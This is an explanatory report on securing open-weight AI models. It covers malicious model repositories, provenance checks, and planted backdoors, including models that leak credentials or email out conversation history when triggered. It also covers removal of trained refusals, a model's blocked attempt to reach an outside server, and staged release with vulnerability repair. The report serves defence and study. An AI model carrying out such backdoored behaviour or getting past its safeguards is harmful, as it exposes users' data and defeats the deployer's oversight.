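*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) points out that a model repository can also contain custom code and deployment instructions. Some models won't run without that code. In May 2026, attackers used such code to spread ordinary malware. They copied the description of Privacy Filter, OpenAI's open model for removing personal information from text, into a repository with a similar name. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number. On Windows machines, the repository's code stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The security firm HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar loader, one of them under the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

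This attack didn't depend on the weights. The firm could have avoided it by following the link from OpenAI's website, or by refusing to run the code that came with the model. Pickle, an older format for model files, can also run code as soon as someone loads the file, while the newer Safetensors format holds only data. Hugging Face requires Safetensors and a security scan before customers can import a model into Microsoft's Azure cloud through its integration, but F5 Labs warns against treating a repository scan as a guarantee. The firm should also pin the revision, which means recording the exact version it approved and ignoring later changes until it has checked them.

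These precautions are cheap, but people skip them. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security blames the rush to adopt new models, in IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*

The original model may also be too large for the firm's hardware, so other people publish compressed copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, but it changes the stored numbers, so the developer's hash and signature no longer match. The safest course is to download the signed original and compress it in-house. Otherwise the firm has to trust whoever made the copy. Either way, it should test the copy it will run, because compression or fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the model seems just as capable.

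If a copy's origin is unclear, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* can be used to compare its structure, tokenizer and weights with those of known models and calculate a score for common ancestry. This can expose a false label, but it probably can't rule out tampering, since a copy with a few altered weights is still very similar to its parent. Labels can also be true but incomplete. Cisco's *Models Don’t Have Passports* notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models descend from weights that Alibaba trained.

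### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

Microsoft and NVIDIA put these checks in order in a joint paper for companies. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, it groups 30 specific types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias.

The two companies advise deployers to start by checking the file's signature, to confirm that the file is the one its developer published. If there is no signature, the deployer should record the file's integrity as an open risk. The deployer should then test the model's behaviour. After deployment, it should watch for new variants of the model, changes to its repository, new kinds of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. It should also keep controls that it can change quickly, such as input filters,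 output moderation and rate limits, because retraining a model can take too long when a new threat appears.

Provenance comes first because, in the paper's words, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Two different files can answer every test question identically and still give different answers to questions outside the test.

The paper also warns that companies running open models on their own infrastructure may have to supply controls that a closed model's provider would run for them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, goes further, telling CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The paper's more careful wording is better, since a hosting provider's safeguards still apply to the open models it runs. A firm that runs the model itself becomes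 responsible for filtering, monitoring accounts and responding to new forms of misuse.

Microsoft and NVIDIA both have a commercial interest in companies feeling able to run open models. But their advice on provenance would hold whoever gave it, and Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, likewise puts the duty to secure the system on the business that deploys it, in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

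On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing the risks found. NVIDIA developed the tools with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). They should make the behavioural tests easier, but they can't replace the provenance check.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

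A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the model's input. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. It then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. The researchers concluded that almost nothing in use today would detect this.

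Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe studied a memory component found in some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In a controlled experiment, they planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of the parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the memory of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A user who had the original file's hash could have detected either change immediately by comparing hashes.

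Ordinary testing is much less likely to find a hidden trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a far rarer trigger. The attack is also cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, spent under $100 and about an hour making an open model write code with a serious security flaw, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. She found that larger models were even easier to compromise.

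The firm also cannot count on further training to clean a suspect model. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a study by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. The three existing defences the researchers tried either missed the backdoor or caught it by accident.

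Scanners do better, but they have limits. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lays the groundwork for a scanner that looks for memorised training examples and for unusual internal activity around possible triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. However, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that Microsoft doesn't claim it finds every kind of backdoor.

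In a later project named Lazarus, Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by modifying fewer than 10 of a model's neurons (its basic computing units), with no retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents could spot the changes when asked to look, but that reliable detection required comparison with the original weights. Such an implant tends to make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights across the whole model. The February scanner might miss the implant because planting it involves no training examples for the model to memorise.

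Researchers made all these backdoors themselves, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. That is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to notice. The fake Privacy Filter, however, was a real attack that used a simpler method, so a firm with little time should check the publisher and the accompanying code before it examines the model's neurons for backdoors.

### What a sandbox still limits

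A sandbox can limit a backdoor that tries to access something outside its permissions. ProjectDiscovery's altered model would have had little to leak if the harness had held only placeholder credentials, and egress control could have blocked the outbound connection.

In October 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere saw a sandbox block a connection attempt by a model that nobody is known to have tampered with. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for catching malware downloads, and the model tried to send a short test text to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers thought the cause was probably habit from training on Alibaba's own cloud rather than espionage, but the block was useful to the deployer in either case. The researchers also objected that Cohere, a potential rival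 of Alibaba, had steered the model instead of measuring how often this happened unprompted.

A sandbox offers much less protection when the harmful action uses a permission the agent needs. In one demonstration from the Tokyo study, the altered model produced a request to email out the conversation history in 75% of trials once conversations were long enough. An application that lets the model send email would carry out this request unless a person had to approve the message.

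Rules about files and networks do not stop a model from sabotaging the work itself. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment in which a researcher altered several open models to repair code correctly, but also to add one harmless marker line when the code came from the Linux kernel. Neither that line nor the vulnerable code from Paxton-Fear's model breaks such rules. As with the calendar repair, catching them takes a code review or a separate security test.

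The agent's sandbox also doesn't stop malware in a model file, because it runs on the inference server when the server loads the file. The server therefore needs its own protection.

### The inference server and the application

An inference server receives every prompt and may log it. This firm's prompts could include source code and customers' appointments. Anyone who takes over the server can read the prompts, use the hardware at the firm's expense, or replace the weights.

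Network exposure is the easiest of these problems to prevent. The server should accept connections only from the applications that need it, over an encrypted private network. The firm can test this by checking that an attempt to connect from outside, for instance from a phone on a mobile network, fails.

The server should require authentication even on a private network. Each application should have its own key, so that the firm can cancel one without disrupting the others. Ordinary users should have no access to the functions that load or change models. A key identifies the application but not the employee using it, so if the calendar application lets staff ask about appointments, it must check which appointments each person may see before it puts them in the prompt.

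Inference software also needs to be patched quickly. It processes text, images and files from many people, and a flaw in how it reads them could let a crafted request run code on the server. Delay is dangerous because fixes to open-source inference software are public, as were the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into attacks. Pinning can delay these updates, so the firm should keep the approved weights unchanged while it updates the software around them, and then rerun its tests.

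Finally, the server should be separate from sensitive systems. Once the weights are in place, it seldom needs the internet, and it doesn't need the firm's customer database or administrator passwords. The inference program should be able to read the weights but not change them. An attack like Lazarus requires write access to the stored weights. A compromised account or storage system could provide that access, so the firm should also recheck the hash each time the server loads the model.

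The application is the last place for a check. It can limit how many requests each user makes, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and hold risky actions for approval.

### Two checklists for deployers

In the lists below, "sourced" means the named work recommends the measure or reports its use, and "inferred" means the measure follows from the risks described above. The division between small firms and critical infrastructure is a judgement.

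**Minimum for a small firm**

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Verify the developer's signature, or record its absence as an open risk | Sourced: Microsoft and NVIDIA, via Help Net Security |
| Pin the approved revision and review any code that comes with it | Sourced: *The Custody Envelope Threshold* |
| Accept weights only in Safetensors or another format that can't run code | Sourced: *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, for imports to Azure |
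| Test the exact copy that will run, on the firm's own tasks | Inferred |
| Keep the server off the public internet and require a key for each application | Inferred |
| Make one person responsible for updating the inference software | Inferred |
| Run agents in a sandbox with few permissions and restricted outbound traffic | Sourced: Microsoft, via Help Net Security |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Sourced: Microsoft, via Help Net Security |
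| Review the model's code before using it | Inferred |

A firm that uses a hosting provider never receives the model file, so it can't run the file checks itself. It can ask which version the provider runs and whether the provider verified the signature.

An operator of a power grid or a hospital has more to lose and is a more likely target. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) grades security controls from 0 to 3, and its top grades are a reasonable standard for such an operator. These include attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographic proof of the software it is running. But neither attestation nor comparing the model file with the original weights can reveal a backdoor already in those weights, so the operator also has to limit what the model can control.

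**Additional measures for critical infrastructure**

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reject any model without a valid signature | Inferred; signing is the top grade for provenance in the risk assessment framework |
| Compare every copy and every update with its declared base model | Sourced: Microsoft, via Help Net Security |
| Load new files first on an isolated machine with no network | Inferred |
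| Keep an automated, signed inventory of all software components | Sourced: the risk assessment framework |
| Use attestation on the inference server | Sourced: the risk assessment framework, for vision models |
| Monitor the running model live, with alerts | Sourced: the risk assessment framework, for vision models |
| Encrypt any weights fine-tuned on confidential data | Inferred; the framework grades weight encryption in general |
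| Keep a way to withdraw a model, including cached and fine-tuned copies | Sourced: *The Custody Envelope Threshold* |
| Give the model no direct route to equipment controls | Inferred |

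## What a developer can do before publishing the weights

Both checklists protect only the organisations that choose to follow them, and an attacker has no reason to. Any reduction in deliberate misuse therefore has to come earlier, while the developer still holds the only copy of the weights. The developer can change what the model learns, try to make the weights harder to alter, find out what an attacker could get from them, and decide whether and when to publish them.

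### Trained refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its trained refusals, often at modest cost. For example, Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

Those percentages come from separate experiments, as ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* points out, so they aren't a range for one overall failure rate. Techniques that left the weights unchanged worked in 64% and 92% of tests. The 100% figure is for a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered, using about 2,200 hours of GPU time at a cost of about $4,400. The altered copy refused only about 2% to 12% of the harmful requests in three public test sets. It was as good at science as the original, and its scores on some of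 the cyber tests fell by only a few per cent.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its comparison partly reflects where each model runs, since outsiders can't alter weights that stay on Anthropic's servers. But two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, found similar weaknesses in another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

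Refusals still deter casual users, and a hosting provider's customers can't remove them by altering the weights. However, even honest deployers can lose them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A developer deciding whether to publish should assume that the refusals will soon be gone.

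### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, a developer can run software over the training documents and discard those on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. This data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, whereas refusal training leaves it there and teaches the model not to use it. An attacker who removes the refusals from a model trained on filtered data therefore gains much less, and has to teach the model the missing material.

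Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why filtering training data should work better for some subjects than for others. The company, which recently released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, argues that much dangerous biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols, reagents and experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. As early evidence, it cites work including O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which filtering lowered models' scores on tests of harmful capability and left unrelated abilities intact.

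Thinking Machines still calls this an open question. A model that reasons well enough might reconstruct what the developer filtered out of the training data, and dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary technical knowledge to remove cleanly. An agent that can browse the web can also look up what the model never learned, so filtering protects best when the missing material is hard to find online.

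Cyber skills are much harder to filter out because they overlap with ordinary coding. To fix a crash, a programmer has to find the input that causes it and work out what that input does to the program's memory, and an attacker who wants to exploit the crash starts with the same work. If a developer removed every document that teaches this, the model would be much worse at repairing software. An agent can also make up for missing knowledge by trial and error, since it can change a failed exploit and run it again within seconds. Trial and error is far slower in biology, where each attempt may need a laboratory and days of work.

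### How much filtering achieved in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to filter out cyber skills anyway in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in late October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), which summarizes Moonshot's account, reports that the model became better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

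Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the filtering, using an internal benchmark of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version solved 81.0%.

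On these figures, the filtered model failed on 19% of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. That would be a useful reduction in capability, but the benchmark may be too small to establish it. Moonshot also gives scores of 57.1% and 85.7% for two other models, and all four results match a test with 21 tasks (12, 17, 18 and 19 successes). If the benchmark does have 21 tasks, filtering made a difference of only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

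The Indian Express reported in October that nobody had independently verified the results, and that even the filtered model outperformed its predecessor. So the filtering may have slowed the growth of cyber capability in Moonshot's models, but it didn't reverse it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put the filtered model's weights on Hugging Face in early November. Outsiders have been able to test that model since then, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the comparison.

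The table gives the cyber scores, in per cent, published with the release, as reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. ExploitBench scores count partial progress towards an exploit, so they are higher than the share of complete exploits.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (filtered) | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
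| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | Not given | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | Not given |

K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 on all three tests, although Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks and Moonshot had tried to remove such tasks from K3.1 Pro's training. One likely reason is that Moonshot started from K3, so the weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking before the filtering began. The general coding tasks that Moonshot kept probably taught the model more about hacking. A developer could learn more by filtering from the start of training, but that would be extremely expensive for a model of this size.

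Filtering can also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If filtering makes the model worse at finding flaws, it will help these organisations less. A well-funded attacker can retrain the model on the missing material, which a small hospital probably can't do.

Few developers publish a comparison of results with and without a safety measure, and Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to do so. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks would make such a comparison much more convincing.

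### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training aims to produce safeguards that still work after someone else retrains the model. During training, the developer simulates an attack by retraining a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour. The developer measures how harmful the copy has become, adjusts the original so that the same retraining would achieve less, and checks that the model's ordinary abilities haven't suffered. The developer repeats this many times with different simulated attacks.

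But the developer can rehearse only the attacks it thinks of, and a real attacker may use another method, more data or a longer training run. Estimating how much an attack costs is therefore more useful than asking whether any attack works. Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 cost about $4,400. A safeguard that made this a hundred times more expensive would raise the cost to $440,000, which would stop a hobbyist but not a state or a rich criminal group. Only one attacker has to pay this, because whoever succeeds can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

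O'Brien and colleagues present data filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards. They reason that an attacker has to supply knowledge the model never had, which takes more work than bypassing refusals to reach knowledge it already has. The approach is promising for biology but much less so for cyber, where Moonshot's filtered model could still solve about four in five exploit tasks before anyone had tampered with it.

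Thinking Machines believes more research is needed on removing specialised dangerous knowledge, whether by filtering or by later training. A developer deciding today whether to publish a strong cyber model can't count on either method.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

If a model refuses a dangerous task during a test, the test can't show whether the model could have done it. A developer that tests only the unmodified model may therefore badly underestimate the risk of publishing it. To avoid this, the developer can also modify a copy as an attacker might and test that.

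Before publishing Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on offensive cyber tasks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified models gave no new help with these and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

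Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3, by contrast, lost most of its refusals and kept most of its abilities, including the ability to write exploits. Testing a modified copy can therefore show whether a model has little dangerous ability behind its refusals, like Inkling, or a great deal, like GLM-5.3. Anthropic published its result about a month after the weights came out. The test cost $4,400, so Z.ai could easily have afforded to run it before releasing them.

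Even this kind of test can underestimate the worst case. Training a model to comply reveals what it can already do, but an attacker might also teach it new skills or build a better harness for it. Thinking Machines cites research by Wallace and colleagues (2025) that uses fine-tuning to estimate the worst-case risks of open-weight models, and credits OpenAI with the framework for this work. The developer of a model near the frontier should train at least one copy on an isolated machine to be as dangerous as possible, and base its decision about publishing the weights on what that copy can do.

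A model's size offers some protection, though not much. IT之家 puts the weights of K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, so hardly anyone can run the model at home, let alone retrain it. But an attacker can rent the hardware to retrain it, and others can then download the altered copy.

### Staged release, step by step

None of these measures makes a highly capable model safe to publish by itself, so timing matters. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a growing circle of users before it publishes the weights. It learns from each stage, and defenders get a head start. A cautious version has five steps:

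1. **Test.** The developer tests the normal model and a deliberately modified copy, and lets outside testers do the same. It writes down in advance which results would stop the release.
2. **Limited access.** A small group of approved users can send requests to the model, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer filters and logs the requests and can cut anyone off.
3. **Defender access.** The developer adds people who maintain widely used software or protect important networks, so that they can look for flaws and prepare. Some may need to fine-tune the model for this work. A few safety researchers may need to examine the weights themselves.
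4. **Decision.** The developer compares what it has learned with the conditions it wrote down. It can publish, wait or keep the model closed.
5. **Publication.** The developer releases the weights along with their hashes, a signature and the test results.

The developer can reverse any of the first four steps but not the fifth, so Thinking Machines recommends a fine-tuning service as an intermediate stage. Customers can train the model on their own data without receiving the weights, and the provider can still monitor them and revoke their access. Such a service allows more misuse than question-and-answer access, but less than publication. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in recommending this stage because it runs such a service, called Tinker, but the argument is sound.

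Thinking Machines acknowledges a tension in staged release. Defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for it, but each additional user might misuse it. The stages also have to move quickly, because a defence built around one model may be out of date a few months later.

A developer that delays publication may also lose the benefit if a competitor publishes a similar model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about a month after Kimi K3's weights appeared, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro about two months after that. At this pace, one company's delay might give defenders weeks, or a few months at most. The delay may still be worthwhile, depending on how many flaws they can repair in that time.

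### Two frameworks and one actual delay

Thinking Machines and Özcan et al. both want developers to use evidence to decide when to publish. Z.ai used a simpler method for GLM-5.3, delaying the release for a short, fixed period.

| | Thinking Machines | Özcan and colleagues | Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before publication | Widens from a limited group to monitored public use, with fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Depends on the model's risk, with restrictions where misuse is a credible threat | Selected security partners and verified users for the most sensitive functions |
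| What allows publication | Evidence about the model and about society's defences | Credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated | The end of about two weeks of checks |
| Who takes part | The developer, outside testers, defenders and researchers | Developers, evaluators, standard-setters and governments | The developer and its chosen partners |
| Main gap | No exact conditions yet for moving to the next stage | No common standard for developers to apply | No published condition for cancelling the release |

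KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai delayed the release to carry out more security checks and strengthen the model's safeguards. In the meantime, it limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Axios reports that the partners used the model in controlled environments.

But the restrictions ended when the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on users. Whatever work Z.ai did on the safeguards in those two weeks didn't stop Anthropic from getting past them a month later.

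The delay was more useful as a head start than as a chance to improve the refusals. For two weeks, the partners could use the model to look for flaws while the public couldn't download it. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had said which test results would make it wait longer. Setting the length in advance was convenient for users and investors, but the amount of work defenders have to do doesn't depend on a developer's launch schedule.

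Moonshot's restrictions before publication were looser. It offered K3.1 Pro to the public through its apps and API about twelve days before it published the weights. This gave Moonshot time to watch for misuse but gave defenders no period of exclusive access.

A restrictive licence doesn't solve the problem either. Companies that offer K3.1 Pro as a service and have annual revenue above $20 million must sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot could use these agreements to require large hosting providers to monitor for misuse, but the agreements would have no effect on an attacker who runs a private copy. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

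### Dangerous compared with what?

A developer also has to decide what to compare its model with, and this choice can determine whether it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Moonshot compares its models with closed ones and says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot claims that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

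Moonshot's standard would rarely stop a release. Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so most would pass a three-month test without any filtering. The standard also doesn't account for the controls on closed models. If a closed model can write a certain exploit but its developer blocks most attempts to misuse it, publishing an equally capable open model adds a great deal of risk.

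Thinking Machines' standard is stricter, but it gets weaker every time someone publishes a stronger model. In July 2026, Kimi K3 would have had trouble meeting it, because K3 was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model. By September, K3 would have passed easily, because the more dangerous GLM-5.3 was already available. In effect, the least cautious developer sets the limit for everyone. Thinking Machines partly guards against this by also asking whether a new model makes existing capabilities easier to use.

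Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a fixed limit, such as not publishing any model that completes more than a certain share of exploit tasks after modification. But a company that adopted such a limit alone would lose users to competitors, and attackers would download a competitor's model instead. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025 and found no commonly adopted standard. They observed that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

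### Testing Kimi K3 without the power to stop it

Outside testers can help with the decision, but the developer may not wait for them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that date, which was unusually early. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came 22 days after Z.ai published the model, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the weights were released.

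The institutes found that K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what customers can normally get from them.

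In AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

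*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, describes K3 as substantially more reliable than earlier open models over long sessions, because it kept track of its attacks and recovered better from failures. As with GLM-5.2, however, its search for vulnerabilities did not lead to a proven security impact.

AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. Moonshot published the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

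The assessment was still worth doing. It gave defenders an independent account of the model before attackers could download it, and it showed that defenders shouldn't rely on K3's refusals. Its findings on complete exploits were reassuring, but about a month after K3's weights appeared, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which could write them.

It is harder to say whether the assessment influenced Moonshot. Four days was too little time for much retraining, and attackers could have removed stronger refusals anyway. Moonshot filtered cyber data from K3.1 Pro three months later, and the institutes' findings may have contributed. But according to Maier's summary, the company's concern came from its own measurements of the model.

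A power to ban the release might not have changed the outcome either, because K3 was far from the frontier and a few preliminary tests would have been weak grounds for a permanent ban. A power to postpone it would have been more useful. With a few more weeks, the institutes could have run the rest of their tests and examined a modified copy, while software maintainers used the hosted model to look for flaws. Moonshot would have lost some time but could still have published the weights afterwards.

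## Repairing vulnerable software before attackers have the model

The time gained by postponing a release is useful only if somebody repairs software with it. In the usual plan, a developer gives defenders early access to a restricted model. The defenders use it to find flaws, the maintainers of the affected software write fixes, and users install them. By the time an open model of equal ability appears, the flaws it would find most easily should be gone.

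Repairing flaws before attackers have the model works only if capable models tend to find the same flaws, and some evidence suggests they do. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. OpenAI and the Google-owned firm Wiz later found them independently, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. This overlap also makes delay dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model can find the flaws that defenders found but didn't repair.

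The largest trial of the plan began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing single exploits, was available for download by the end of August. Defenders therefore had a little under five months, including Z.ai's two-week delay.

### From a finding to an installed fix

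Finding flaws is now the fastest step, and checking them is the first bottleneck. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91% of those as real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

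Anthropic now also sends unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who ask for them. This speeds up disclosure but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He had analysed 34 by early November, and 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities.

Maintainers have fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic has reported them. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Tuskira of about nine weeks of Glasswing reports. Anthropic reported roughly 25 verified flaws a day, and maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5. Maintainers acknowledged reports quickly, in a median time of about five hours. But according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average,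 and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

A broken fix can be worse than a late one, because it shows attackers where the flaw is while users believe they are safe. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub that were later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026). For example, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube fixed a flaw in March and then needed three more rounds of fixes, the last in August.

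The last bottleneck is installing the updates. A flaw in one component may affect many products, each of which needs its own update, and companies test updates before installing them. Testing usually takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages, according to Help Net Security. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw.

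Tuskira estimates that companies install a fix three to five months after a flaw is privately reported. On that estimate, they would have installed the fix between July and September for a flaw reported in early April, and between September and November, after GLM-5.3 came out, for one reported in June. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for open models therefore gives defenders enough time to fix the first flaws they find, but not most of the later ones.

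### What Glasswing, Daybreak and Open Source Shield have fixed

Glasswing has the best public record of the three main repair programmes. The table covers only open-source software, and its May figures come from Help Net Security. The November figures come from the dashboard of Anthropic (2026), except for the number of possible flaws, which Infosecurity Magazine took from the same dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
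|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers fixed about 3.2 flaws a day between those two dates, twice the earlier rate. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

The true number of fixes is uncertain. Patrick Garrity of the research firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings. VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger showed 202. But Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it probably undercounts fixes, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. On either count, the great majority of the reported flaws had no known fix.

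Large organisations with paid security staff did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. According to Techzine, Glasswing's partners reported over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, though that figure doesn't show how many they repaired. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June.

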